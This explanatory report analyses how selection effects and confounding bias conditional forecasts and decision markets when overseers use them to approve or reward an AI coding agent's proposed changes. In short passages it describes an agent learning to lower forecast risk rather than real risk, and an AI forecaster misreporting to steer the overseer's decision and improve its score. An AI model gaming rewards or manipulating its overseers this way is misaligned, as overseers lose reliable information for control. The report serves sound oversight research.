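# Selection effects in conditional forecasts used to score AI actions

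## Judging an AI's action by a forecast of its consequences

A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is, given that a particular action is taken, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank raises interest rates, or an outage if an engineer installs new software. Such forecasts can help people who supervise AI systems, because they must approve or reject many proposed actions long before the consequences arrive. But people usually take an action in different circumstances from those in which they decline it, so a forecast can be accurate about what will follow the action and still mislead about what the action causes. This gap is called a selection effect when it arises because the choice of action is related to the outcome.

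### The parts of the scheme

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, proposes replacing the code that retries failed payments in a company's payment service. The tests pass, but the company cares whether the service will suffer a serious outage in the next six months, under loads and alongside other changes that no test reproduces. Today, someone has to merge or reject the change and, if the agent is still in training, someone also has to give it a reward.

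The overseer is the person or system that decides which action to execute or reward (economics papers call this party the principal). The coding system is the agent. The overseer asks a forecaster how likely a serious outage is if the change is merged. The forecaster, which some papers call the expert, may be a person, a market or another AI model. Suppose it answers 12 percent. The overseer then applies a decision rule, such as merging any change with a forecast below 15 percent or choosing whichever of several proposals has the best forecast. If the change was merged, the overseer can check the forecast against what happened six months later. If the change was rejected, the forecast can't be checked, because nobody will ever learn what the change would have done.

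Meta already uses a similar scheme. Its Diff Risk Score, a fine-tuned version of the company's Llama language model, estimates the probability that a code change will cause a production incident. Meta says the scores helped it eliminate major code freezes, periods when developers had to hold back their changes.

An overseer can use the forecast to choose among proposals or to reward an agent in training. With three candidate patches and outage forecasts of 12, 9 and 20 percent, an overseer choosing among them merges the second. In training, the overseer can give the patch with a 12 percent forecast a reward of 0.88 without ever running it, and the training algorithm then makes the agent more likely to produce similar patches. A forecast error does more harm in training, because it can lead to a lasting change in the agent's behavior. The agent learns to do whatever lowers the forecast chance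 of an outage, which is good only to the extent that the forecasts reflect what its actions cause.

### What follows an action and what it causes

People with high levels of vitamin D in their blood die at a markedly lower rate than people with low levels. They are also thinner and richer on average, smoke less and exercise more. Vitamin D levels therefore help predict whether a stranger will die this year, but deciding whether to take a supplement requires an estimate of the supplement's effect. Randomised trials, which assign the supplement by chance, suggest a small benefit at most.

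Suppose vitamin D has no effect on survival, and consider an invented population of 1,000 people. Of these, 500 are robust and have a 1 percent risk of death this year, while 500 are frail and have a 3 percent risk. High vitamin D is more common among the robust, with 400 of them having it compared with 100 of the frail. The expected number of deaths is 4 + 3 = 7 among the 500 people with high vitamin D, a rate of 1.4 percent, and 1 + 12 = 13 among the 500 with low vitamin D, a rate of 2.6 percent. The death rate is about half as high in the high group, yet raising everyone's vitamin D would leave the overall rate unchanged at 2 percent.

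The 1.4 percent is a conditional probability, written P(Y | A), where Y is the outcome and A is the action or condition. The 2 percent is the probability of Y if somebody imposed A from outside, regardless of other circumstances, and is written P(Y | do(A)). In this report, a conditional forecast estimates P(Y | A), and a causal forecast estimates P(Y | do(A)).

Statisticians have a second way to write this, in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y_A be the outcome that would occur if the overseer executed A. For the patch, Y_A is 1 if merging it would lead to an outage and 0 if it would not, and Y_A has its value whether or not the overseer goes on to merge. The two forecasts become:

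- causal: P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y_A = 1)
- conditional: P(Y | A) = P(Y_A = 1 | the overseer executes A)

The causal forecast averages over every situation in which the overseer might face the patch, and the conditional forecast only over those in which the patch goes in. A line of algebra gives the gap between them:

P(Y | A) − P(Y | do(A)) = (1 − P(A)) × [P(Y_A = 1 | A executed) − P(Y_A = 1 | A not executed)]

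In the vitamin D example this comes to 0.5 × (1.4 − 2.6) = −0.6 percentage points, the change from 2 to 1.4. No record of past outcomes contains the last term, because it describes what would have happened if someone had done A on the occasions when nobody did.

For that reason, causal forecasts are hard even to score. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) distinguish unconditional forecasts, P(Y), from conditional and causal ones, and note that benchmarks built on real events ordinarily cannot score causal forecasts because only one history happens. They use simulated histories instead. They save a game of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of Civilization, change one thing in the saved file, and run the altered game to its own outcome.

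### Called-off bets and decision markets

A market can produce a conditional forecast by means of a called-off bet, which the parties unwind if its condition fails. Suppose a trader pays 12 cents for a contract on the payment service. If the overseer merges the patch and an outage follows within six months, the contract pays $1. If the overseer merges and no outage follows, it pays nothing. If the overseer rejects the patch, the trader gets the 12 cents back. The trader's expected profit in dollars is

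P(A) × [P(Y | A) − 0.12]

A trader who buys at 12 cents, and who puts the chance of merging at 30 percent and the chance of an outage after merging at 20 percent, expects to make 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.12) dollars, or 2.4 cents. The chance of merging affects the size of the expected profit but not its sign. As long as trading does not affect the merge decision, anyone who thinks the conditional probability is above 12 percent should buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower should sell. A settled price of 12 cents is therefore a rough consensus on P(Y | A), not on P(Y | do(A)), which the contract does not refer to.

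Readers can easily mistake a conditional probability for a causal one. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives an example from a market on the war in Ukraine, run for points rather than money. The market put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone. Related markets put the overall chance of a launch at 6 percent and the chance of a declaration at 5 percent. The probability of both was therefore 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9 percent. That left 5.1 percent for a launch without a declaration, and dividing by the 95 percent chance of no declaration gives 5.4 percent. By these prices, a launch was over three times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one. Dynomight thought the obvious reading, that the zone itself would bring on a clash, was probably right. But the prices would also be consistent with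 the zone doing no harm and its declaration merely revealing that leaders were aggressive enough to take other, riskier steps.

The economist Robin Hanson had the idea of using such prices to guide decisions. In *Policy Markets*, a web page dated 25 April 1996, he proposed bets on whether the United States would go to war, some called off if Bill Clinton lost the coming election and others if he won. The difference between the two prices would bear directly on how to vote. Hanson also saw that traders could avoid refunds by exchanging assets that pay only in one combination of events. If an asset that pays $1 in the event of "merge and outage" sells for 3.6 cents, and one that pays $1 in the event of "merge" sells for 30 cents, the ratio is again 12 percent. In 1999 he published an article titled "Decision Markets", and in a talk of the same name (Hanson 1999) he gave the example of a market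 estimate of crime given gun control. The term "decision market" now means a set of markets, one per action, whose prices guide or make the decision. Hanson went on to propose government by such markets, which he named *Futarchy*. A policy would be judged by comparing the market's estimates of national welfare if the country adopts it and if it does not.

In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the proposal a simple combination of two old ideas, that speculative markets gather information well and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a decision. Conditional markets were running in 1996, the year of his web page. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, describe how the Iowa Electronic Markets let people trade that year on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on the Republican nominee.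 Organisations willing to act on the prices took much longer to appear. Weidener and Shilina (2025), in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, cite the blockchain project Optimism, which used conditional markets to rank 23 candidates for grants and funded the five with the best forecasts.

### Scores that make honesty pay

An overseer who consults a single AI model has no market to reward accurate forecasts and needs another way to reward them. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its highest expected reward for reporting what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

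The commonest example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier in a meteorological journal. The forecaster reports a probability r. The outcome then counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the loss is the squared distance between outcome and report. If the true probability is p, the loss is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

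expected loss = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The first term comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no report can reduce it. The second penalizes reports that differ from p, and it is zero only when r = p. A forecaster who believes the patch carries a 20 percent risk and reports 20 percent has an expected loss of 0.16. Lowering the report to 5 percent to please an overseer who wants to merge raises the expected loss to 0.1825.

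The derivation treats p as fixed and assumes that the report will be scored. In the overseer's scheme, the report is scored only if the action goes ahead, just as the trader's bet counts only then. The expected loss is therefore P(A) times the expression above, with P(Y | A) replacing p. If the report has no influence on what the overseer does, P(A) is a constant that scales every report's loss equally, and honest reporting still minimizes the expected loss. But a decision rule is meant to give the report that influence, which makes P(A) depend on the report.

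### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasts are useful to an overseer only if they are good. Until recently, good forecasts were slow and expensive because they came from teams of people, but AI systems have changed that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, reported that the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. (Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.) The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had closed by July 2026, with several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters'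 median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

The human data in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a stake, but the objection is sound, if limited. Other evidence points the same way as the institute's, though less strongly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, set a team of the best AI forecasters against a team of ten professionals on 99 questions in early 2026. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance (95 percent interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI entrant.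 Then in September an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

All of these contests consist mostly of ordinary questions about what will happen. The overseer's question is conditional, and there is less evidence of how well AI systems answer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on such questions, about a year before the post, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions. FutureSearch nonetheless sells conditional forecasts as a standard option, described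 in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, and forecasts the world with and without the condition together to keep the two forecasts coherent. There is hardly any evidence of how well AI systems make causal forecasts. Lee and his colleagues tried two interventions in their simulated games, a change of government and a gift of 500 gold, and they present the results only as demonstrations.

### Two ways to go wrong

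Better forecasters alone will not make the scheme safe, because two of its faults do not depend on forecasting skill. One is that the forecast may estimate the wrong quantity. Called-off bets and Brier scores both reward even a perfect forecaster for reporting P(Y | A), the probability of the outcome in cases where the action is taken, which can differ from the risk due to the action itself. If the overseer merges only patches that a senior engineer has privately reviewed, 12 percent may be an excellent estimate of the outage risk among merged patches but far too low for the same patch merged without that review. An agent rewarded on the basis of that estimate gets credit for the engineer's judgment.

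The forecaster may also have a reason to lie. Its report affects whether an action goes ahead, and therefore whether anyone will ever check the report. A forecaster can sometimes improve its expected score by steering the overseer towards a different action.

Hanson listed early versions of both problems as open in *Conditional Markets*, a set of lecture slides. He used "decision selection bias" to describe what happens when traders suspect that the deciders will act on information the traders lack, and he judged such cases to be rare. Under "incentives to bias", he asked whether an interested party could buy a favourable decision by trading at a loss. A forecaster paid by a scoring rule can have a motive to influence the decision even without an outside interest in it, because doing so could improve its own score.

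## When a conditional forecast differs from the effect of the action

The gap between a conditional forecast and a causal one comes from how the overseer decides. Someone who can describe that decision process can therefore often work out the gap's direction and rough size before seeing any outcomes.

### The fair price of a called-off bet

Suppose a called-off bet on action A pays Y_A, which can be 1 or 0, as with the outage, or an amount such as a share price. Let q be the probability that the overseer executes A, given everything anyone knows at the moment of decision, including the overseer's private information. If the overseer merges exactly the patches that pass a private review, q is 1 for a patch that passed and 0 for one that failed. If the overseer decides by tossing a fair coin, q is 0.5 for every patch. A trader who buys earlier, without seeing the review, is uncertain about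 both q and Y_A.

A buyer who pays p gains Y_A − p if the overseer acts and nothing otherwise. Since q already reflects all the relevant information, whatever luck remains in the decision has no connection with the outcome, and the buyer's expected profit is

E[q × (Y_A − p)] = E[Y_A q] − p × E[q]

Competition among traders pushes this towards zero, so the fair price is

p = E[Y_A q] / E[q]

This is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, in which each situation counts in proportion to the chance that the overseer would act in it. The causal forecast is the plain average, E[Y_A]. The covariance of two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is Cov(Y_A, q) = E[Y_A q] − E[Y_A] × E[q]. Subtracting the causal forecast from the price therefore gives

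bias = p − E[Y_A] = Cov(Y_A, q) / E[q]

The derivation assumes that traders share the same beliefs and are risk-neutral. The result also applies to a forecaster graded by Brier score, since the target is the same.

The bias is positive if the overseer is more likely to act in situations where Y_A is high, and negative if the overseer is more likely to act where it is low. When Y is something bad, such as an outage, a careful overseer biases the forecast in the action's favor. The bias is zero if q is the same in every situation, or if it varies for reasons unrelated to the action's outcome, such as which weeks the reviewers take off. The potential-outcomes formula for the gap gives the same number, but using it requires knowing the results of actions that nobody took. The covariance formula depends on q, and an overseer can usually say something about how it decides.

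Dividing by E[q] allows much larger biases for rare actions than for routine ones. Suppose the decision is certain once all the information is in, so that q is always 0 or 1, and let π be the overall chance that the overseer acts. The bias is then at most √((1 − π)/π) standard deviations of Y_A, which is 0.23 for an action that goes ahead 95 percent of the time and 4.4 for one that goes ahead 5 percent of the time. For instance, suppose amputating a leg is the best treatment for a certain cancer only in the one patient in a hundred whose scans show a rare pattern. With amputation, 90 percent of patients with the pattern would survive, compared with 30 percent of the others. If surgeons amputate only when they see the pattern, a called-off bet on survival after amputation is worth 90 cents before the scan, although only 30.6 percent of all patients would survive if everyone had the operation.

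A coin offers an easy check of the formula. Someone has bent it so that it lands heads either 20 percent or 60 percent of the time, and the two are equally likely, which makes the overall chance of heads 40 percent. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 on heads. The seller then scans the coin, flips it if the scan shows at least a 50 percent chance of heads, and otherwise returns the money. So q is 0 for the worse coin and 1 for the better one, and

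- E[Y_A q] = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30
- E[q] = 0.5
- p = 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.60

The covariance is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10, and dividing it by 0.50 gives a bias of 0.20, the difference between 0.60 and 0.40. A trader who refused to pay more than 40 cents would miss profitable trades. At 50 cents, half the purchases are refunded and the other half buy a 60 percent chance of a dollar, for an average gain of 5 cents per purchase.

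The size of the bias depends on the accuracy of the scan. If the scan identifies the coin correctly only 80 percent of the time, q is 0.8 for the better coin and 0.2 for the worse one, and the fair price falls to 52 cents. If the seller ignores the scan and flips at random, the price is 40 cents and there is no bias. The bias in the price can differ from coin to coin, so in a market on two coins the worse one can have the higher price.

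### A decider who knows more than the forecasters

In the overseer's scheme, the senior engineer who privately reviews patches plays the part of the scan. Say that half of the coding agent's patches are sound, with a 4 percent risk of a serious outage, that half are flawed, with a 36 percent risk, and that the forecaster cannot tell them apart. The average risk is 20 percent. If the review leads the overseer to merge 90 percent of the sound patches and 30 percent of the flawed ones, the fair price of a called-off bet on an outage is

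(0.5 × 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.072 / 0.6 = 0.12

That is 8 points too low for a patch that goes in without the review, and the agent's reward of 0.88 should be 0.80.

If a filter is strict enough, a forecast can carry almost no information about the quality of what is being judged. Dynomight discusses a suggestion by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that markets could predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read that person's appeal. Suppose an assistant with excellent judgment reads the appeals first and forwards only those with at least an 80 percent chance of success. Bets on the others are refunded. Anyone who knows about the assistant can then make money by buying at any price below 80 cents without looking at the appeal, so even a hopeless appeal is priced at 80 cents or more.

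What the decider knows may also concern the decider's own motives. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire has just bought a company, and rumour has it that he hates the chief executive and would both fire him and run the company into the ground out of spite. A later version of the example moves the story to Tesla. Traders believe that Elon Musk is a slightly worse chief executive than his likely replacement. They have also heard that the chair of the board may want to ruin him, and would damage Tesla to wipe out his fortune. A dismissal would be a sign that the rumour was true. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

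| | Probability | Chance that the board dismisses Musk | Share price if he goes | Share price if he stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vendetta | 0.9 | 0.1 | $310 | $300 |
| Vendetta | 0.1 | 0.9 | $210 | $200 |

Dismissing Musk adds $10 to the share price whether or not there is a vendetta, so the causal forecasts are $300 if he goes and $290 if he stays. But there is a vendetta in half of the cases in which he is dismissed and in only about 1 percent of those in which he stays. The contract that is called off unless he goes is therefore worth $260, and the one that is called off unless he stays is worth about $299. A reader who treated the difference between these prices as the effect of firing Musk would conclude that it costs shareholders about $39 a share.

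The covariance formula averages over what the forecaster does not know. If the forecaster knows everything that influences the decision, q is a constant and the covariance is zero. In a 2006 article, which he quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson therefore recommended that deciders show speculators their information or let the people who have it trade. This is easy for the engineer's review, because the overseer can give the forecaster a copy. But the chair of a board is unlikely to disclose a vendetta, so traders would have to rely on an insider willing to bet on it.

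### News that arrives before the decision

Sharing information does not help if nobody has it yet. An overseer may ask on Monday for a forecast of the outage risk if a patch is merged, run a load test on Wednesday and decide on Friday. The overseer and the forecaster know the same things on Monday. But if the overseer will merge the patch only after a clean test, an accurate Monday forecast gives the outage risk for a patch that has passed the test. The same is true of the bent coin, because the seller scans it only after selling the contract.

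Hanson proposes shortening the interval between the forecast and the decision. He says organisers should make it clear to speculators that the decision is imminent, so that they need not fear a later decision by people who have learned more. He also proposes measuring prices over a short period announced in advance, and paying extra for information just before it begins, which should bring out news that might otherwise arrive during the measurement. Shortening the interval is easier for an overseer consulting an AI forecaster than for a market organiser, because a model can produce a new forecast minutes before the merge.

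In the extreme case, the outcome causes the action. Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions, but that frightened voters demand after rising emissions have disrupted the climate. Emissions then rise more often in histories with a treaty than in those without one, because the rise leads to the treaty. A board may likewise fire its chief executive because the share price has already fallen. Fixing the dates so that the action comes before the outcome removes this reverse causation. For example, traders can bet on the share price two years from now, on condition that the dismissal happens within the next month. This doesn't solve the case of the spiteful billionaire, because his hatred comes before both the dismissal and the damage.

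### Causes that the choice and the outcome share

Hatred of that sort is a common cause, meaning that it influences both the choice and the outcome. Statisticians call the resulting distortion confounding, and it is why vitamin D levels predict deaths that supplements do not prevent. Economists who study prediction markets have long considered it an open problem, and *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) includes separating correlation from causation among its five.

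A common cause can distort prices even if nobody has private information and everyone agrees that the choice makes no difference. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the LessWrong user Anders_H, shows this with an imaginary American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, is threatening a nuclear attack on the United States, and a rebel has a 3/7 chance of overthrowing him before the election. If Kim stays in power, the chance of an attack is 1/2 and Clinton's chance of winning is 1/2. If he is overthrown, there will be no attack, and Clinton's chance of winning is 1/3. The election result does not affect Kim's decision.

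The causal forecast of an attack is therefore 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7, or about 29 percent, under either president. The fair prices are different. For Clinton, with q equal to 1/2 or 1/3 depending on Kim's fate,

- E[Y_A q] = 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/7
- E[q] = 4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 1/3 = 3/7
- p = 1/3

The same steps give 1/4 for Bush. A voter who read the prices as effects would think that electing Clinton instead of Bush raises the risk of a nuclear attack from 25 to 33 percent, even though every trader knows it does not.

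Waiting until people know whether Kim is still in power would remove this discrepancy. As a commenter on the post observed, the chance of an attack is then the same whoever wins: 1/2 if he is in power and zero if he is not. Traders who cannot wait can bet on the two cases separately, with one pair of markets for the case where Kim survives and another for the case where he falls. A further market on his survival gives the probability of each case. Weighting the cases by these probabilities, as epidemiologists do when they adjust for smoking, gives the causal forecast of 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7.

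Anders_H doubted that this would be practical. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of markets, almost all bets end in refunds, and people may disagree about which causes to include or change their minds while the markets are running. Another commenter replied that the number of markets need not grow so fast if few of the variables directly influence one another. Somebody would still have to draw up the list of causes. Dynomight, who uses a recession as the example of a common cause, dislikes the method because the designer has to include every variable that influences both the choice and the outcome, and exclude any that they influence.

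### Evidential and causal

The two kinds of forecast correspond to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome under P(Y | A), while causal decision theory uses P(Y | do(A)). A called-off bet estimates P(Y | A), so some writers call conditional markets evidential. One example is Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 post *Futarchy implements evidential decision theory*.

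Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Players who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only that box. But the choice can't change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not it is empty, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

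Dynomight makes the argument about markets without these labels, as a case of correlation that does not imply causation, which is more helpful because the problem with the prices in the Korean example can be understood without a view on Newcomb's problem. An adviser who follows evidential decision theory and knows Kim's fate will take it into account and find the same risk of attack under both candidates. If the adviser does not know Kim's fate, it cannot influence the adviser's choice, so the choice is no evidence about it. The error is to condition on a choice while leaving out the reasons behind it, and followers of either theory have cause to correct it. "Evidential" accurately describes the quantity that a called-off bet estimates, but using the word to explain the error can make an ordinary statistical mistake look like a philosophical commitment.

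### When selection reverses the advice

Biased forecasts can still lead to the right choice if the biases are similar for all the options. Hanson drew a figure to show how they can lead to the wrong one. The horizontal axis shows the value of a company's stock if the board dismisses the chief executive, and the vertical axis shows its value if the board keeps him. Speculators know only that the true pair of values lies somewhere inside an oval, with every point equally likely. The board knows the exact point and uses it to decide.

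The fair price of the dismissal contract is then the average horizontal value over the part of the oval in which the board dismisses the chief executive. The fair price of the other contract is the average vertical value over the part in which the board keeps him. Hanson plots the two prices as a single point, the "apparent center", and compares it with the true center of the oval. At the apparent center the company is worth more with the chief executive, even though at the true center it is worth more without him.

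Two possible states of the company are enough to reproduce the reversal:

| | Probability | Value if dismissed | Value if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company struggling | 0.6 | $100 | $80 |
| Company thriving | 0.4 | $110 | $130 |
| Average | | $104 | $100 |

Given what the speculators know, dismissing the chief executive is better by $4. The board, which knows the company's state, dismisses him if the company is struggling and keeps him if it is thriving. The dismissal contract is therefore worth $100 and the retention contract $130. The board makes the better choice in both states, but the difference between the contracts' values does not measure the effect of dismissal, because the board dismisses him only when the company is struggling.

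Hanson says he designed his figure as a worst case, by letting the board decide on the exact point and looking for the most damaging correlation between the two values. He also drew ovals with many other correlations and concluded from them that the problem is "rare overall".

A calculation partly supports him. If the speculators' uncertainty about the two values follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both, the better option always has the higher price, whatever the correlation between the values. With averages of $104 and $100 again, and a standard deviation of $20 for the difference between the two values, the contracts are worth about $110.75 and $109.30. The order is right, but the $4 advantage has shrunk to about $1.50.

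The assumption of equal spread matters a great deal. Suppose the company is worth $100 under the present chief executive and either $60 or $130, with equal probability, under a new one, for an average of $95. A board that knows which value it will be replaces the chief executive only in the good case, so the dismissal contract is worth $130 even though dismissal is worse on average. When a fully informed board chooses between an uncertain option and a known one, the uncertain option always has the higher price, because its price reflects only the cases in which it is better. The ranking is therefore wrong whenever the known option is better on average. An overseer choosing between a new patch and code that has been running for years is in a similar position.

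A board that knew the exact values would not need a market, and less certain knowledge produces a smaller bias, as the imperfect scan did. A count of ovals does not measure how often real decisions pair a familiar option with an unfamiliar one. Hanson thinks theory can only partly answer this question, and hopes to run laboratory experiments. Even a correct ranking would not be enough for an overseer who uses forecasts as rewards or compares them with a fixed threshold, since both uses depend on the size of the forecast.

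### Ford's markets in car features

Field evidence is scarce, and the example that looks most promising involves forecasts of focus-group interest rather than of what would follow from an action. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analyses internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. In 2010, Ford let employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design trade on features that it might add to its cars, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Each contract paid 1 if a focus group's interest in the feature, at a stated price, reached a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. Employees traded against an automated market maker, with prices starting at 0.5, and successful traders improved their chances in a lottery for $100 gift certificates. The data cover 48 features and 5,996 trades over 15 days.

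On average, the price of a trade exceeded the eventual payoff by about 0.11. The overpricing was concentrated in contracts that traded below 0.7. Features with mixed support among employees appear never to have reached the threshold. Prices for the most popular features were more accurate.

Called-off bets cannot account for any of the overpricing, because Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never unwound a trade. In the formula, q was 1 for every feature, so the covariance was zero. Cowgill and Zitzewitz classify these as decision markets. If Ford had cancelled the bets on unpromising features, that would have pushed up the prices of the rest. Ford did make some product decisions based on the trading. InternetNews' *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market* reports that the company abandoned early work on the vacuum cleaner and dropped plans for a bike carrier. Those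 decisions did not affect the bets, which the focus groups settled.

One explanation is optimism about the company's own ideas, and another is that people prefer buying to selling. Ford's data cannot separate the two, because a trader who expected a feature to do well always had to buy. The starting price may have kept the prices of less popular features high, but it does not fully explain the pattern, which is much the same after the first 25, 50 or 100 trades. Google's contracts were designed in a way that made it possible to separate the two explanations, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found signs of both. Google's optimism was strongest in markets on whether projects would finish on time, and project members and their friends were more likely than others to take the optimistic side.

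The record also covers only fifteen days. Ford then began to settle the contracts on final market prices instead of focus-group results, so nobody can tell whether experience would have corrected the overpricing, as it seems to have done at Google. The abstract of the 2013 draft mentions an optimism bias at both companies, but the abstract of the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz 2015, Review of Economic Studies) mentions only Google's. Ford's own account, *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market* (2013), covers a wider range of its markets and reports both strong and weak correlations between predictions and results.

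Even if Ford had cancelled some of its bets, comparing prices with payoffs would not have revealed a selection effect. A fair called-off price is correct, on average, for the actions that go ahead, so the forecaster of the reviewed patches would show no error on average. The 8-point gap would appear only if the overseer merged some patches regardless of the review.

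## Whether the bias disappears when the forecasts make the decision

The senior engineer's review distorts the outage forecast because it affects which patches are merged and the forecaster cannot see it. An overseer could keep such private knowledge out of the decision by promising to follow the forecasts, for instance by merging the patch with the lowest outage forecast at noon on Friday. After that promise, the engineer can influence the decision only by changing the forecasts. Hanson recommends this on Overcoming Bias, arguing that conditional and causal estimates differ in a decision market only if the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect.

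### The case for binding the decision

Let I stand for everything the traders know when trading closes, and suppose the closing prices reflect all of it. Since the decision follows from the prices, anyone who knows I also knows which action will go ahead, and q is exactly 1 or 0. Seeing the overseer execute A then adds nothing to I. For the action that goes ahead,

E[Y_A | I, A executed] = E[Y_A | I]

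The left side is the fair closing price, and the right side is the causal forecast given what the traders know. Common causes such as Kim's fate therefore don't bias the price here, whether or not the traders know about them.

The argument applies only to the closing price. A trader who buys on Tuesday has to allow for what others may learn by Friday. Dynomight makes the point with the bent coin, replacing the scan with a market. Other people trade similar contracts for a while, and the seller flips the coin only if the price settles above 50 cents. Suppose it settles there for 70 percent of the better coins and 30 percent of the worse ones. The fair price for an early buyer is then

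(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.48

The coin's chance of heads is still 40 percent. The extra 8 cents come from the other traders' knowledge, which works like a poor scan.

### The two-coin experiment

In June 2025 Dynomight published an example in which this effect ranks the worse option first, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned it into a real market. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's description of the rules. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 percent chance that side is heads. Twenty-four hours before trading closes, the organiser reveals which side it is. After the close, he flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

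Everyone could see that A was more likely to land heads, but traders still pushed B's price to about 0.90. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

The traders had good reason to pay so much. Let x be the price of a contract on B, and let c be the chance that the organiser cancels B's market if B turns out to be the tails coin. If B is the heads coin, its price should rise to nearly 1 after the reveal, the organiser flips it, and the buyer gains 1 − x. If B is the tails coin, the buyer gets a refund with probability c and loses x otherwise. The expected profit is

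0.59 × (1 − x) − 0.41 × (1 − c) × x

Setting this to zero gives the break-even price

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

This is the weighted average from the covariance formula, with q equal to 1 for the heads coin and 1 − c for the tails coin.

| Chance of a refund if B is the tails coin | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 |
| 4% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 84% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A price of 0.90 therefore implies that traders put c at about 84 percent. A value just over 4 percent would have been enough to lift B's price above A's, which should be 0.60 whatever happens to B. Hanson solves a slightly different version, in which the organiser has the same small chance of flipping the wrong coin whichever kind B is. In that version, a price of 0.90 corresponds to an error rate of about 14 percent. Neither figure is a reliable measure of what people believed, because the stakes were play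 money and some users may have traded for fun.

The early prices were a misleading guide to the coins, but the procedure still makes good decisions. If traders respond sensibly to the reveal, the organiser flips B when it is the heads coin and A otherwise, which produces heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836. Always choosing A would give 0.60. Dynomight accepts that the closing prices did reflect causality. The risk is to people who use the earlier prices, such as an overseer who trains an agent on Monday's forecast for a decision due on Friday.

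Dynomight then changed the rules so that the bias could last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading at once, a 2 reveals B's nature, and any other number changes nothing. Until one of the two events occurs, each is equally likely to come first. If trading ends first and B has the higher price, the organiser flips a coin with a 59 percent chance of heads. If the reveal comes first, the buyer wins with the heads coin and gets a refund with the tails coin. The break-even condition is

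½ × (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0

which gives x = 0.74. B therefore leads throughout, and half the time the organiser flips it without anyone having learned anything.

With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. The same calculation gives a price of 0.62 for a trick coin with a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin. That price would still be higher than A's, so a sudden close would lower the chance of heads by 15 points.

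### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased under both sets of rules, and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He disputes how much this matters. He points out that in both cases traders set a price, then information may arrive, and then somebody decides. He says he discussed this sequence in a talk as early as October 1999, and he thinks practical uses of futarchy can avoid it if organisers announce the moment of decision and let insiders trade.

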